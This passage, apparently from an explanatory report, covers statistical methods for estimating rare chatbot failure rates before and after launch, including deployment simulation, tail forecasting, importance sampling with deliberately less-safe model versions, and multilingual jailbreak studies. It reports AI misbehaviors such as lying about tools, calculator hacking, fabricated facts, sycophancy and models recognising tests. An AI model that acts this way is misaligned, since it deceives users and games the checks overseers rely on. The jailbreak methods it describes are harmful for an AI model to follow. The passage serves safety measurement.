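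*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes how small samples often can't show a developer whether extra training has made a failure rarer. Two thousand outputs from each model, with and without the training, typically contain no failures.

OpenAI's much larger samples are also too small to settle some comparisons. Unsafe self-harm assistance fell from 5.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 to 3.7 in GPT-5.4. With samples of about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, those rates are roughly 10 and 26 cases, so the difference in rates could easily be due to chance. The rate of hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 (about 36 and 273 cases), which is far more than chance would explain.

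Tracking many behaviors at once requires still more conversations. With 20 behaviors and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the company should expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed. To hold the chance of any false alarm to 5%, it must test each behavior at a 0.25% false-alarm rate. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per 100,000 then takes about 800,000 conversations per arm. Checking the results repeatedly as they arrive increases that number again.

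A company could test the new model on fewer conversations by comparing it with the old model's past failure rate. If millions of past conversations show that the old rate is 5 per 100,000, the company needs only about 180,000 conversations with the new model to detect a rise to 10 per 100,000. This works only if the old model's rate would have stayed the same during the preview. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behavior, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation, but a company that relied on the past rate could still mistake an unusual week for a worse model.

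### Many conversations from the same people

All these figures assume that conversations are independent, but the preview's million conversations come from 50,000 people, and conversations from the same person tend to be similar.

Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If each user holds m conversations, it is

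1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of total variance that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if a user's conversations are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if all of a user's conversations turn out the same way. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would carry as much information.

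| ρ | Design effect with 20 conversations per user | Effective sample size of one million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 840,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345,000 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 50,000 |

The value of ρ for chatbot misbehavior is uncertain and probably differs between behaviors. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, measured ρ in another setting. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407.

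Running the preview longer can't make up for having few users. As one user's conversations accumulate, their effective number approaches a maximum of 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives this limit for repeated ratings of the same item. If ρ is 0.1, each user can contribute at most the equivalent of ten independent conversations. Doubling the length of the preview raises its effective sample size from 345,000 to 408,000, while doubling the number of users raises it to 690,000.

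Heavy users reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose 45,000 of the preview's users hold 10 conversations each and the other 5,000 hold 110 each. The average is still 20, but more than half of the conversations come from a tenth of the users. The average in the formula must then be weighted by each user's number of conversations, which raises it to 65. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect rises from 2.9 to 7.4 and the effective sample size falls to 135,000.

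The company can avoid much of this loss through its choice of which conversations to grade. If graders can read only 10,000, they can take one from each of 10,000 users. Reading 20 conversations from each of 500 users takes the same amount of grading but, when ρ is 0.5, gives only as much information as about 950 independent conversations. However, sampling one conversation per user gives light users as much weight as heavy ones, so the company has to reweight the results to estimate the failure rate across all conversations. This sampling can also miss harm that builds up over several conversations.

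A company that has already collected clustered data can estimate the uncertainty directly from that data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error more when results within each group are more alike.

### Susceptible users and long conversations

The design effect is only an approximation for rare failures, as Kaur notes, but clustering always makes a preview more likely to miss them. A simple calculation shows how much more likely. Suppose the failure rate is 3 per million conversations and graders examine all one million conversations in the preview. If every user is equally at risk, the expected number of failures is three, and the chance of seeing at least one is 95%. Now suppose instead that only a few users talk in a way that triggers the failure, and that it occurs in a fixed share of their conversations.

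| Who is at risk | Original preview | Twice as long | Twice as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 95% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 user in 33,000, in 10% of their conversations | 73% | 77% | 93% |
| 1 user in 167,000, in 50% of their conversations | 26% | 26% | 45% |

The failure rate is the same in every row. In the last row, however, the preview probably includes no susceptible users, so extending it would probably only add conversations that go well. After launch to 50 million users, about 300 people would be susceptible. Each would have about ten bad conversations every two weeks, which is likely to do more harm than 3,000 people having one bad conversation each.

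Some evidence suggests that language model failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models' errors on mathematics problems followed systematic patterns instead of being spread evenly. Kaur cites Anthropic's tests of Claude 2, which sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts. Four prompts led to a response judged worse than a refusal, and one of those four disrupted the model in about half of them. Both examples concern prompts, but failures would also cluster by user if users kept returning to the same kind of prompt. How strongly chatbot failures concentrate in particular users is still an open question.

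Long conversations create a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot turns hostile only after 30 turns, and only in 1 of every 1,000 conversations that last that long. If 1 in 1,000 preview conversations is that long, only 1,000 of the million conversations could reveal the fault, and the expected number of failures is one. If no failure appears, n in the rule of three is 1,000, so the preview cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 among long conversations.

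The failure rate can then rise after launch even if the model doesn't change. If new users are more curious and 1 conversation in 50 reaches 30 turns, the overall rate rises from 1 in a million to 20 in a million. Something like this may have happened with Bing between the Indian preview and the February launch. A company can guard against this by recruiting some preview users who hold long conversations and by reporting failure rates separately for each range of conversation lengths.

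Some harms, such as a user's dependence on the chatbot, take weeks of use to develop. Under WHO's handbook, patients return seven days after treatment begins, because a shorter follow-up could miss slow reactions such as liver damage. Likewise, a two-week preview can't reveal a failure that takes a month of daily conversations to appear, however many people take part.

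## Estimating failures too rare for a preview to show

A failure rate depends on how often users send messages that put the model at risk of failing and how likely the model is to fail when they do. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 contains an insult, and that the model answers an insult with abuse 1 time in 1,000. The failure rate is then one in a million, and a preview needs three million graded conversations for a 95% chance of showing the fault. A developer who already has a collection of users' insults can get the same chance by running 3,000 tests with them before anyone outside the company uses the model.

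Researchers have developed this idea in two ways. Some replay large samples of old conversations to a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Others use a smaller set of prompts to try to estimate failure probabilities too low to observe in a few thousand attempts.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues call the first approach deployment simulation. They carried it out at OpenAI in five steps:

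1. They drew a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to that message and deleted everything after it.
2. The new model wrote the next reply, in conditions as close to real use as they could arrange.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
4. They fixed the grading instructions for each known misbehavior. The share of replies that the grader flagged became the forecast of the failure rate.
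5. After the launch, they applied the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compared the results with the forecast.

This method doesn't require guessing what users will ask. It also reduces the risk that the model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional safety and capability tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations. On this measure and two related ones, simulated conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

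By June 2026, OpenAI had added the method to its pre-launch safety review. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI again used past traffic to estimate rates of disallowed content.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million real conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. They first tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehavior would become more or less common, and compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", past user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the cases that both methods covered, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

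Those percentages come from only 13 cases. The simulation was right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so gave no forecast. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks from five cases to two, with nine right out of ten against seven.

The simulation was also compared with a simpler method, which assumed that each misbehavior would be exactly as common with GPT-5.4 as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study did not support the hypothesis that simulation is more accurate. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

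| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The average score depends mostly on three of these behaviors. The simulation's gain on lying about tools roughly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

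A company deciding whether to launch can never get a warning from a forecast of no change. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and only the simulation predicted that. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. The company doesn't know before the launch which group a behavior belongs to.

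The largest error was on calculator hacking, which the simulation predicted would almost disappear. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to it. This kept the model and users the same as in real use, but most of the largest errors remained, so the old conversations were not the main problem. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed too much from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect imitation of ChatGPT's conditions, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

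Imitating those conditions is harder when a model uses tools, because its next step depends on what a website or file contained at the time, and an unreleased model can't safely repeat such actions on live systems. For coding work inside OpenAI, the researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses, then asked a judge to tell the real transcript from the simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time and records of past tool responses.

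OpenAI also did not finish all its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before launch. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, and a revised set on April 20, when the model was in use but the team had not yet looked at its failure rates. After looking, the team corrected two errors in the comparison data. None of the three versions beat the "same as last model" forecast by more than chance could explain. The March version did not clearly beat the challenging prompts either, so the headline figures overstate the evidence that OpenAI could have had a better forecast on launch day.

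### Changes during a single deployment

Even a perfect simulation forecasts failure rates only for the period its conversations come from. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behavior, those rates varied more within a deployment than between models. They found larger changes between models only above the 75th percentile.

One possible reason is that users' habits change, for example with school terms. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods to cover such seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

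A forecast made before the first country's launch may be out of date by the time the fourth country joins, even if the model is the same. Repeating the simulation before each stage, with conversations from the latest weeks, would take few resources compared with the launch.

### Forecasting the worst queries

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million replayed conversations will probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from much smaller samples. Because a prompt can be dangerous even if the model's first reply to it is harmless, they use each prompt's probability of failure, which they call its elicitation probability.

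If a developer measures this probability for 1,000 prompts, most values will be close to zero and a few will be higher. The next 100,000 prompts from the same users will probably include some that are riskier still. Jones and colleagues estimate how much riskier from the way the highest values rise as the sample grows.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is a rough guide to the riskiest prompt among n. The calculation converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. It then assumes that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes toward which the extremes of large samples tend. In that case, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. At the score that belongs to Q(n), this share is 1/n by definition. Solving for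 Q(n) gives

−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a). The developer estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the sample.

For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and 1 prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). As n grew tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrank by a quarter, from −4 to −3. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in n.

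| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares estimating rare behaviors to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

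Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against sets up to 1,000 times larger. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts rather than only the riskiest.

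A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can still separate a failure that will probably never occur from one that will occur every day. A bigger limitation is that most of the tests used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, instead of counting harmful replies. A computer can calculate that probability without generating any replies. In a smaller test, the researchers did generate replies, at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the test took about a million replies, as many as there are conversations in the hypothetical preview. The researchers suggest saving effort by dropping prompts that look harmless after a few attempts.

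Forecasting from the hypothetical preview to the first two weeks of the full launch means extrapolating by a factor of 1,000, about the largest factor Jones and colleagues tested. If the company can rerun only the 10,000 conversations its graders read, the factor is 100,000, well beyond their evidence. They also propose using the method after launch, tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far to measure how close the model is to a failure. A company could then update the forecast as each stage adds conversations.

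### Using a less safe version of the model

If a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, measuring that probability by repetition takes tens of thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of replies needed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by using importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They collected replies from a less safe version of the model, which fails often, and then corrected for the difference between the two versions.

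To make the less safe version, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference to its activity while it writes. They then weight each harmful reply x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly that reply and q(x) is the probability for the less safe version. Anyone who has the models can easily calculate both. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the total number of replies, harmful or not.

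Suppose the less safe version writes 500 replies, of which 125 are abusive, and each of those is 2,500 times less likely to come from the original. Each abusive reply gets a weight of 1/2,500 of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or 1 in 10,000. In practice the weights differ from reply to reply, which introduces errors. If the less safe version swears at users but the original belittles them politely, the sample will contain a lot of swearing with tiny weights and hardly any polite belittling, and the estimate will probably be far too low.

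Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies when they tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

A related technique mixes the two versions in varying proportions. The developer measures how often each mixture fails, starting where failures are common, and extends the trend to the original model. If a mixture with 60% of the original fails in 10% of its replies, one with 70% in 1%, and one with 80% in 0.1%, the estimate for the original is 1 in 100,000. In a test on Qwen 3 4B, another small open model, the technique needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to identify the prompts that could make the model fail, which is an easier task than estimating the exact probabilities.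 The technique also assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the original's share of the mixture, which nobody has shown for other models or kinds of failure.

### Newer methods and a dispute about accuracy

Both techniques need a version of the model that fails in the relevant way, and building one may require examples of the failure, which are hard to find if it is rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the less safe version on a signal that shows how close a reply comes to the failure. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method needed on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, including the computing used for training. They tested it on events defined by the presence of particular words or word fragments,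 in models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate a rare failure's frequency without using a less safe version of the model. They start many replies with the original model, pause at intervals, and devote more of the remaining effort to the unfinished replies that seem to be heading toward the failure, which they identify from the model's internal activity.

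The least encouraging results come from Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*. They had a very small model answer each of 20 prompts 50 million times to measure the true probability of behaviors such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They then tested ways to make these behaviors more frequent, including the method Angell and colleagues used. None was both computationally efficient and faithful to the original model's behavior. Adding to the model's internal activity produced the behavior often enough in only 12 of 21 tasks. This method succeeded in every swearing task but in none of the goblin tasks, regardless of how common the behavior was originally.

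Among the methods that needed little compute, the most accurate used instructions written by another model, and their probability estimates were off by a factor of roughly 20 to 90 on average. Training the model on real examples of the behavior reduced the error to a factor of about four, but took nearly four million replies or similar steps. A developer who sampled that many ordinary replies would have seen even the rarest behavior in the test dozens of times, and could have estimated its probability by counting.

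These findings do not directly contradict those of Angell and colleagues, who worked with larger models and mostly with harmful requests. Models are trained to refuse such requests, and researchers know how to weaken a refusal. Abuse in a long argument, like the replies Gupta received from Bing, may be harder to produce on demand. The accuracy comparison by Angell and colleagues also excluded any request that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary attempts, so it did not test accuracy on the rarest failures, where the savings would matter most.

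Xun and colleagues found that when a less safe version resembled the original too little for the number of replies drawn, the estimate was mostly too low. A very low estimate from importance sampling may therefore mean that the model is safe or that the less safe version was a poor substitute for it. Trying several less safe versions would help a developer tell which, because a failure that one version misses may show up in another.

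### Taking the methods to a new country

For a country launch, the methods differ in what they need to know about the people there.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs from the new country |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Failure rate in ordinary use | A random sample of local conversations |
| Forecasting the worst queries | Failure probability of the riskiest of many prompts | A random sample of local prompts, each run many times |
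| Importance sampling, or mixing model versions | Failure probability for a given prompt | Risky prompts as local users would word them |

A company that is upgrading a chatbot already in use in Indonesia can replay past Indonesian conversations to the new model, and may learn more about common failures than it would from a small preview. A company entering Indonesia for the first time has only the conversations that Indonesian speakers held elsewhere. If 0.1% of a collection as large as OpenAI's 1.3 million were in Indonesian, that would be 1,300 conversations. By the rule of three, finding no failures in them would still allow a failure rate as high as 230 per 100,000, several times the rate at which GPT-5.4 produced harassment. Indonesian speakers abroad may also ask about different things than people in Indonesia do.

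Old conversations can be a poor match even without a change of country. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, because OpenAI notes that outside researchers generally can't see companies' private conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, which is encouraging for conversations two years out of date. But WildChat's users were also ChatGPT users, and the researchers reported rates for ChatGPT traffic overall, not by country or language, so the study doesn't show how well a forecast made with American conversations would hold in Jakarta.

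Jones and colleagues assumed that later prompts come from the same source as earlier ones, and did not test what happens when they don't. Prompts from a new country may differ from the earlier ones, so the forecast may not hold there. A company could make a separate forecast for each language in which it has enough prompts, but each forecast depends on the ten riskiest prompts in its sample, and a small sample from a new language may contain none of the riskiest local requests.

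A prompt's failure probability does not depend on where the user lives, but it is hard to know which prompts to test. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in English, without trying to trick the model being tested, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Some of the very low starting figures may be underestimates of the kind Xun and colleagues describe, which would exaggerate the change. But ordinary sampling can easily confirm a probability of 19%, so a developer who had tested only the original wording would have been badly misled.

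Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* how strongly a failure rate can depend on the choice of prompts. They measured how often models write extremely long answers or repeat themselves endlessly when given artificial prompts assembled by a mathematical procedure. To find rare cases, they kept the worst-scoring tenth of the prompts, varied them, and repeated the selection until they reached the failure. If this took two rounds of selection and 30% of the last group failed, they estimated the failure rate at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method needs no access to a model's inner workings, so they could also apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

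When Eshra and colleagues changed the procedure that assembled their prompts, the estimate for the same model changed by up to two orders of magnitude. Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself on about 5% of one set of prompts and 0.09% of another. They say that their figures do not estimate failure rates in actual use, and the prompts look nothing like what people write. Differences between countries may well be much smaller, but a failure rate measured with one population's prompts still depends on that population as well as on the model.

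When a company lacks conversations from a region, the best remedy is to collect some there, as a preview does. After a week in Indonesia, the company could take 10,000 local conversations and have the model answer each one 100 times. The resulting million replies would reveal faults that users had missed only by chance. But replaying the conversations would not make up for how few there are. If 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a message that triggers the fault, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, no matter how many times the company replays it.

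### What only live users can show

A replayed conversation contains the old model's replies. If the old model was polite for 29 turns, the new model writes turn 30 of a polite conversation, even if its own replies would have started a quarrel by turn 10. Replay can also cause hostility that wouldn't otherwise occur. Microsoft could have given the new Bing the conversation that Gupta posted and checked whether it still turned hostile. But a model that sees several hostile replies attributed to itself may continue in the same tone, even if it would never have become hostile on its own.

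Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found that it did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring about average failure rates, which depend mostly on ordinary conversations. It is weak evidence about a fault that appears only after a long argument, because such conversations are too few to affect the average. The forecast for replies that encourage emotional reliance was a third of the real rate. This could be because the behavior develops between a user and a particular model, though the "same as last model" forecast was almost as far off, and the simulation's technical faults may also have contributed.

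Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to whole conversations by having a second model play the user. The results would then depend on how well that model imitates people, including people in a country where the company has no conversations to train it on. Estimation also gets harder because the weights of successive replies multiply. If the weights of individual replies typically differ by a factor of two, their product over 30 turns could vary by a factor of up to a billion, and a handful of conversations would determine the estimate.

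People also change what they do once they have a new model. They learn what it is good at and bring it problems they would not have given the old one, or they share a prompt that gets past its restrictions. If the model comes with a new tool, no old conversation shows anyone using it. Jones et al. and Williams et al. both list such changes among the limits of their methods, and a company can first observe them in a preview.

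A simulation also has no users to complain, so it can't test whether a complaint written in Indonesian would reach the team responsible for the model, or whether anyone there would understand it. The company can find out through a preview, or more easily by sending a few test complaints to its own support desk.

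## How failure rates change with language and culture

A chatbot that behaves well in its first preview country may still behave badly in the next. Measured failure rates can differ between countries for four reasons:

1. People ask for different things. Where psychiatrists are scarce, for example, more users may turn to a chatbot in a crisis.
2. The model responds differently to the same request when it arrives in another language.
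3. People disagree about what counts as harm. A joke about religion may be ordinary in one country and a crime in another.
4. Graders overlook more failures in one language than in another, or users report fewer.

These differences can hide one another, as an example with invented figures shows.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a risky request | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
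| Share of those in which the model fails | 1% | 4% |
| Real failures per 100,000 conversations | 10 | 20 |
| Share of failures that graders flag | 80% | 40% |
| Measured failures per 100,000 conversations | 8 | 8 |

The model fails twice as often in country Y, but the company measures the same rate in both. Local norms can also change the measured rate. Suppose people in country Y object to another 20 replies per 100,000 that people in country X would accept. If graders apply the local norm and flag 40% of those too, the measured rate in country Y doubles to 16 per 100,000, even though the model's replies are the same.

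Most research focuses on how the model responds. Researchers translate one set of harmful requests into several languages and compare the answers. Such a test can show that a model behaves differently in Swahili, but not how often Swahili speakers make harmful requests. Its failure rates are also far higher than in ordinary use, because nearly every prompt asks for something the model should refuse.

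### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, and translated over 6,000 prompts. The full set contained 699 prompts per language and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew the language checked its labels. When the model and the human checkers disagreed, the human label counted.

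On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Answers in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, for which developers have plenty of text. Every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The smaller gaps are hard to interpret, because the results come from a single run, and with 700 prompts per language, chance can produce a difference of four or five points.

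The pattern also varied by topic and by model. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, with gaps of 8 and 14 points between English and the best language. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points on a single topic, so a company could not have inferred one model's safety from the other's.

Some faults were rare or absent in English. Models mixed other languages into their answers in every language except English and French, and in Malay and Cantonese they slipped into similar languages. They invented facts or wrote nonsense more often in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. When one model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological father, it replied with garbled Telugu and then a short English biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon.

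In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes warned the user against a harmful act and then gave partial instructions for it. They did this in English too, mostly in replies about privacy. A grader that checks only for a warning or a refusal at the start of the reply will count these answers as safe.

### How much of the gap remains

The most widely cited figure on this subject is from 2023 and is now outdated. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that harmful requests translated into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time that year. The rate for high-resource languages was below 15%.

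Later models do much better on the same kind of test. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent harmful requests to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Within each model, language had no statistically significant effect on the share of harmful answers to single requests. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, a version of GPT-3.5 had given harmful answers to 83% of Kiswahili requests from the same collection.

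This is good evidence that the very large gaps have closed, but weak evidence that no gap remains. Marx and Dunaiski had only 47 prompts left after discarding poor translations. If a model gave no harmful answers in English, it would have to give at least six in another language (13%) for the difference to be significant on a standard test for small samples. English also had the lowest rate of harmful answers in all seven models, which would be unlikely if language made no difference.

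In conversations of several turns, language had a significant effect on six of the seven models. On average, the models gave harmful answers most often in English (73% of conversations), followed by Afrikaans (69%), Kiswahili (62%), isiZulu (49%) and isiXhosa (46%). Answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa were also more often irrelevant or meaningless, so the lower rates in those two languages probably reflect confusion more than caution.

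When native speakers corrected the translations and held the conversations themselves, the rate rose to 62% in isiZulu and 58% in isiXhosa. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had lowered the earlier rates. That is probably part of the explanation, but the rate also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. The native speakers could adapt to the model's replies, and they tested only three of the seven models, so either difference may have contributed.

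Some small models still fail more often in some languages than in others on single requests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%) when the same prompts were posed in five other languages. The 375 answers are not independent, because they respond to the same 75 prompts. Even so, the eight unsafe answers in Swahili alone would be hard to attribute to chance.

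The largest test of commercial models is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a Stanford study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026). They gave models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and repeated each prompt ten times, which produced 1.9 million answers. Depending on the configuration, 2.3% to 28.1% of the answers were harmful.

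GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts can't explain much of this difference, since a separate check found signs of it in only 2.2% of Grok's answers.

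To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method that psychologists use to analyze exams. They modeled the probability of a safe answer as

σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's general safety, and δ, an adjustment for that model in that language
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
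- γ, how much harder the language makes every prompt
- τ, how much harder the language makes this particular prompt
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

Suppose that α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 0. In English, where γ, τ and δ are zero by definition, the model answers safely 95% of the time. If γ is 0.5, τ is 1 and δ is 0 in Thai, this falls to 82%. A high γ would mean that Thai is riskier on all prompts, whereas a high τ would mean that the developer should look at this prompt. The term δ matters most to a company replacing one model with another, because it captures how a language can be safe with the old model and unsafe with the new one.

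τ tended to be highest for physical harms such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations caused some of the largest values. Answers to the same prompt also varied more from run to run in low-resource languages, so a single run is less reliable there.

The riskier language can depend on the type of request. In one adversarial test, Grok 4.1 Fast answered safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese (Ma, Wang and colleagues, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the Grok family with plainer requests. Open models also differ in which language is riskier. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Olmo's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation on one benchmark, while Llama was most vulnerable in English.

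A chatbot that can use tools may fail when it agrees to use one or when it writes its answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models in seven languages and measured how often they agreed to fetch a web page in response to a harmful request. The average rate rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in other languages, and the rate rose for every model. Translating the web pages alone had no consistent effect on how harmful the answers were. A company that examined only the final answers would not have seen that the models were more willing to fetch pages for harmful requests in other languages.

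Developers' reports on leading models offer less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September, covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Across all seven languages combined, 94.67% of replies were harmless when the researchers used the model alone, and 99.53% were harmless in Anthropic's app, which adds safety instructions. An average can hide a weak language. If six languages scored 96% and the seventh 87%, the average would still be about 94.7%. The results also don't cover Indonesian, so a company planning a preview in Indonesia would not learn how the model performs in that language.

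Developers often pair a model with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that it is unclear whether safety declines outside English because of the model, the classifiers or both. It recommends testing them separately, because the fix depends on which one failed.

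### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

Besides complying with harmful requests, models can misbehave through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because of it. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models for sycophancy in 38 languages, using 1.1 million test items on 33 topics.

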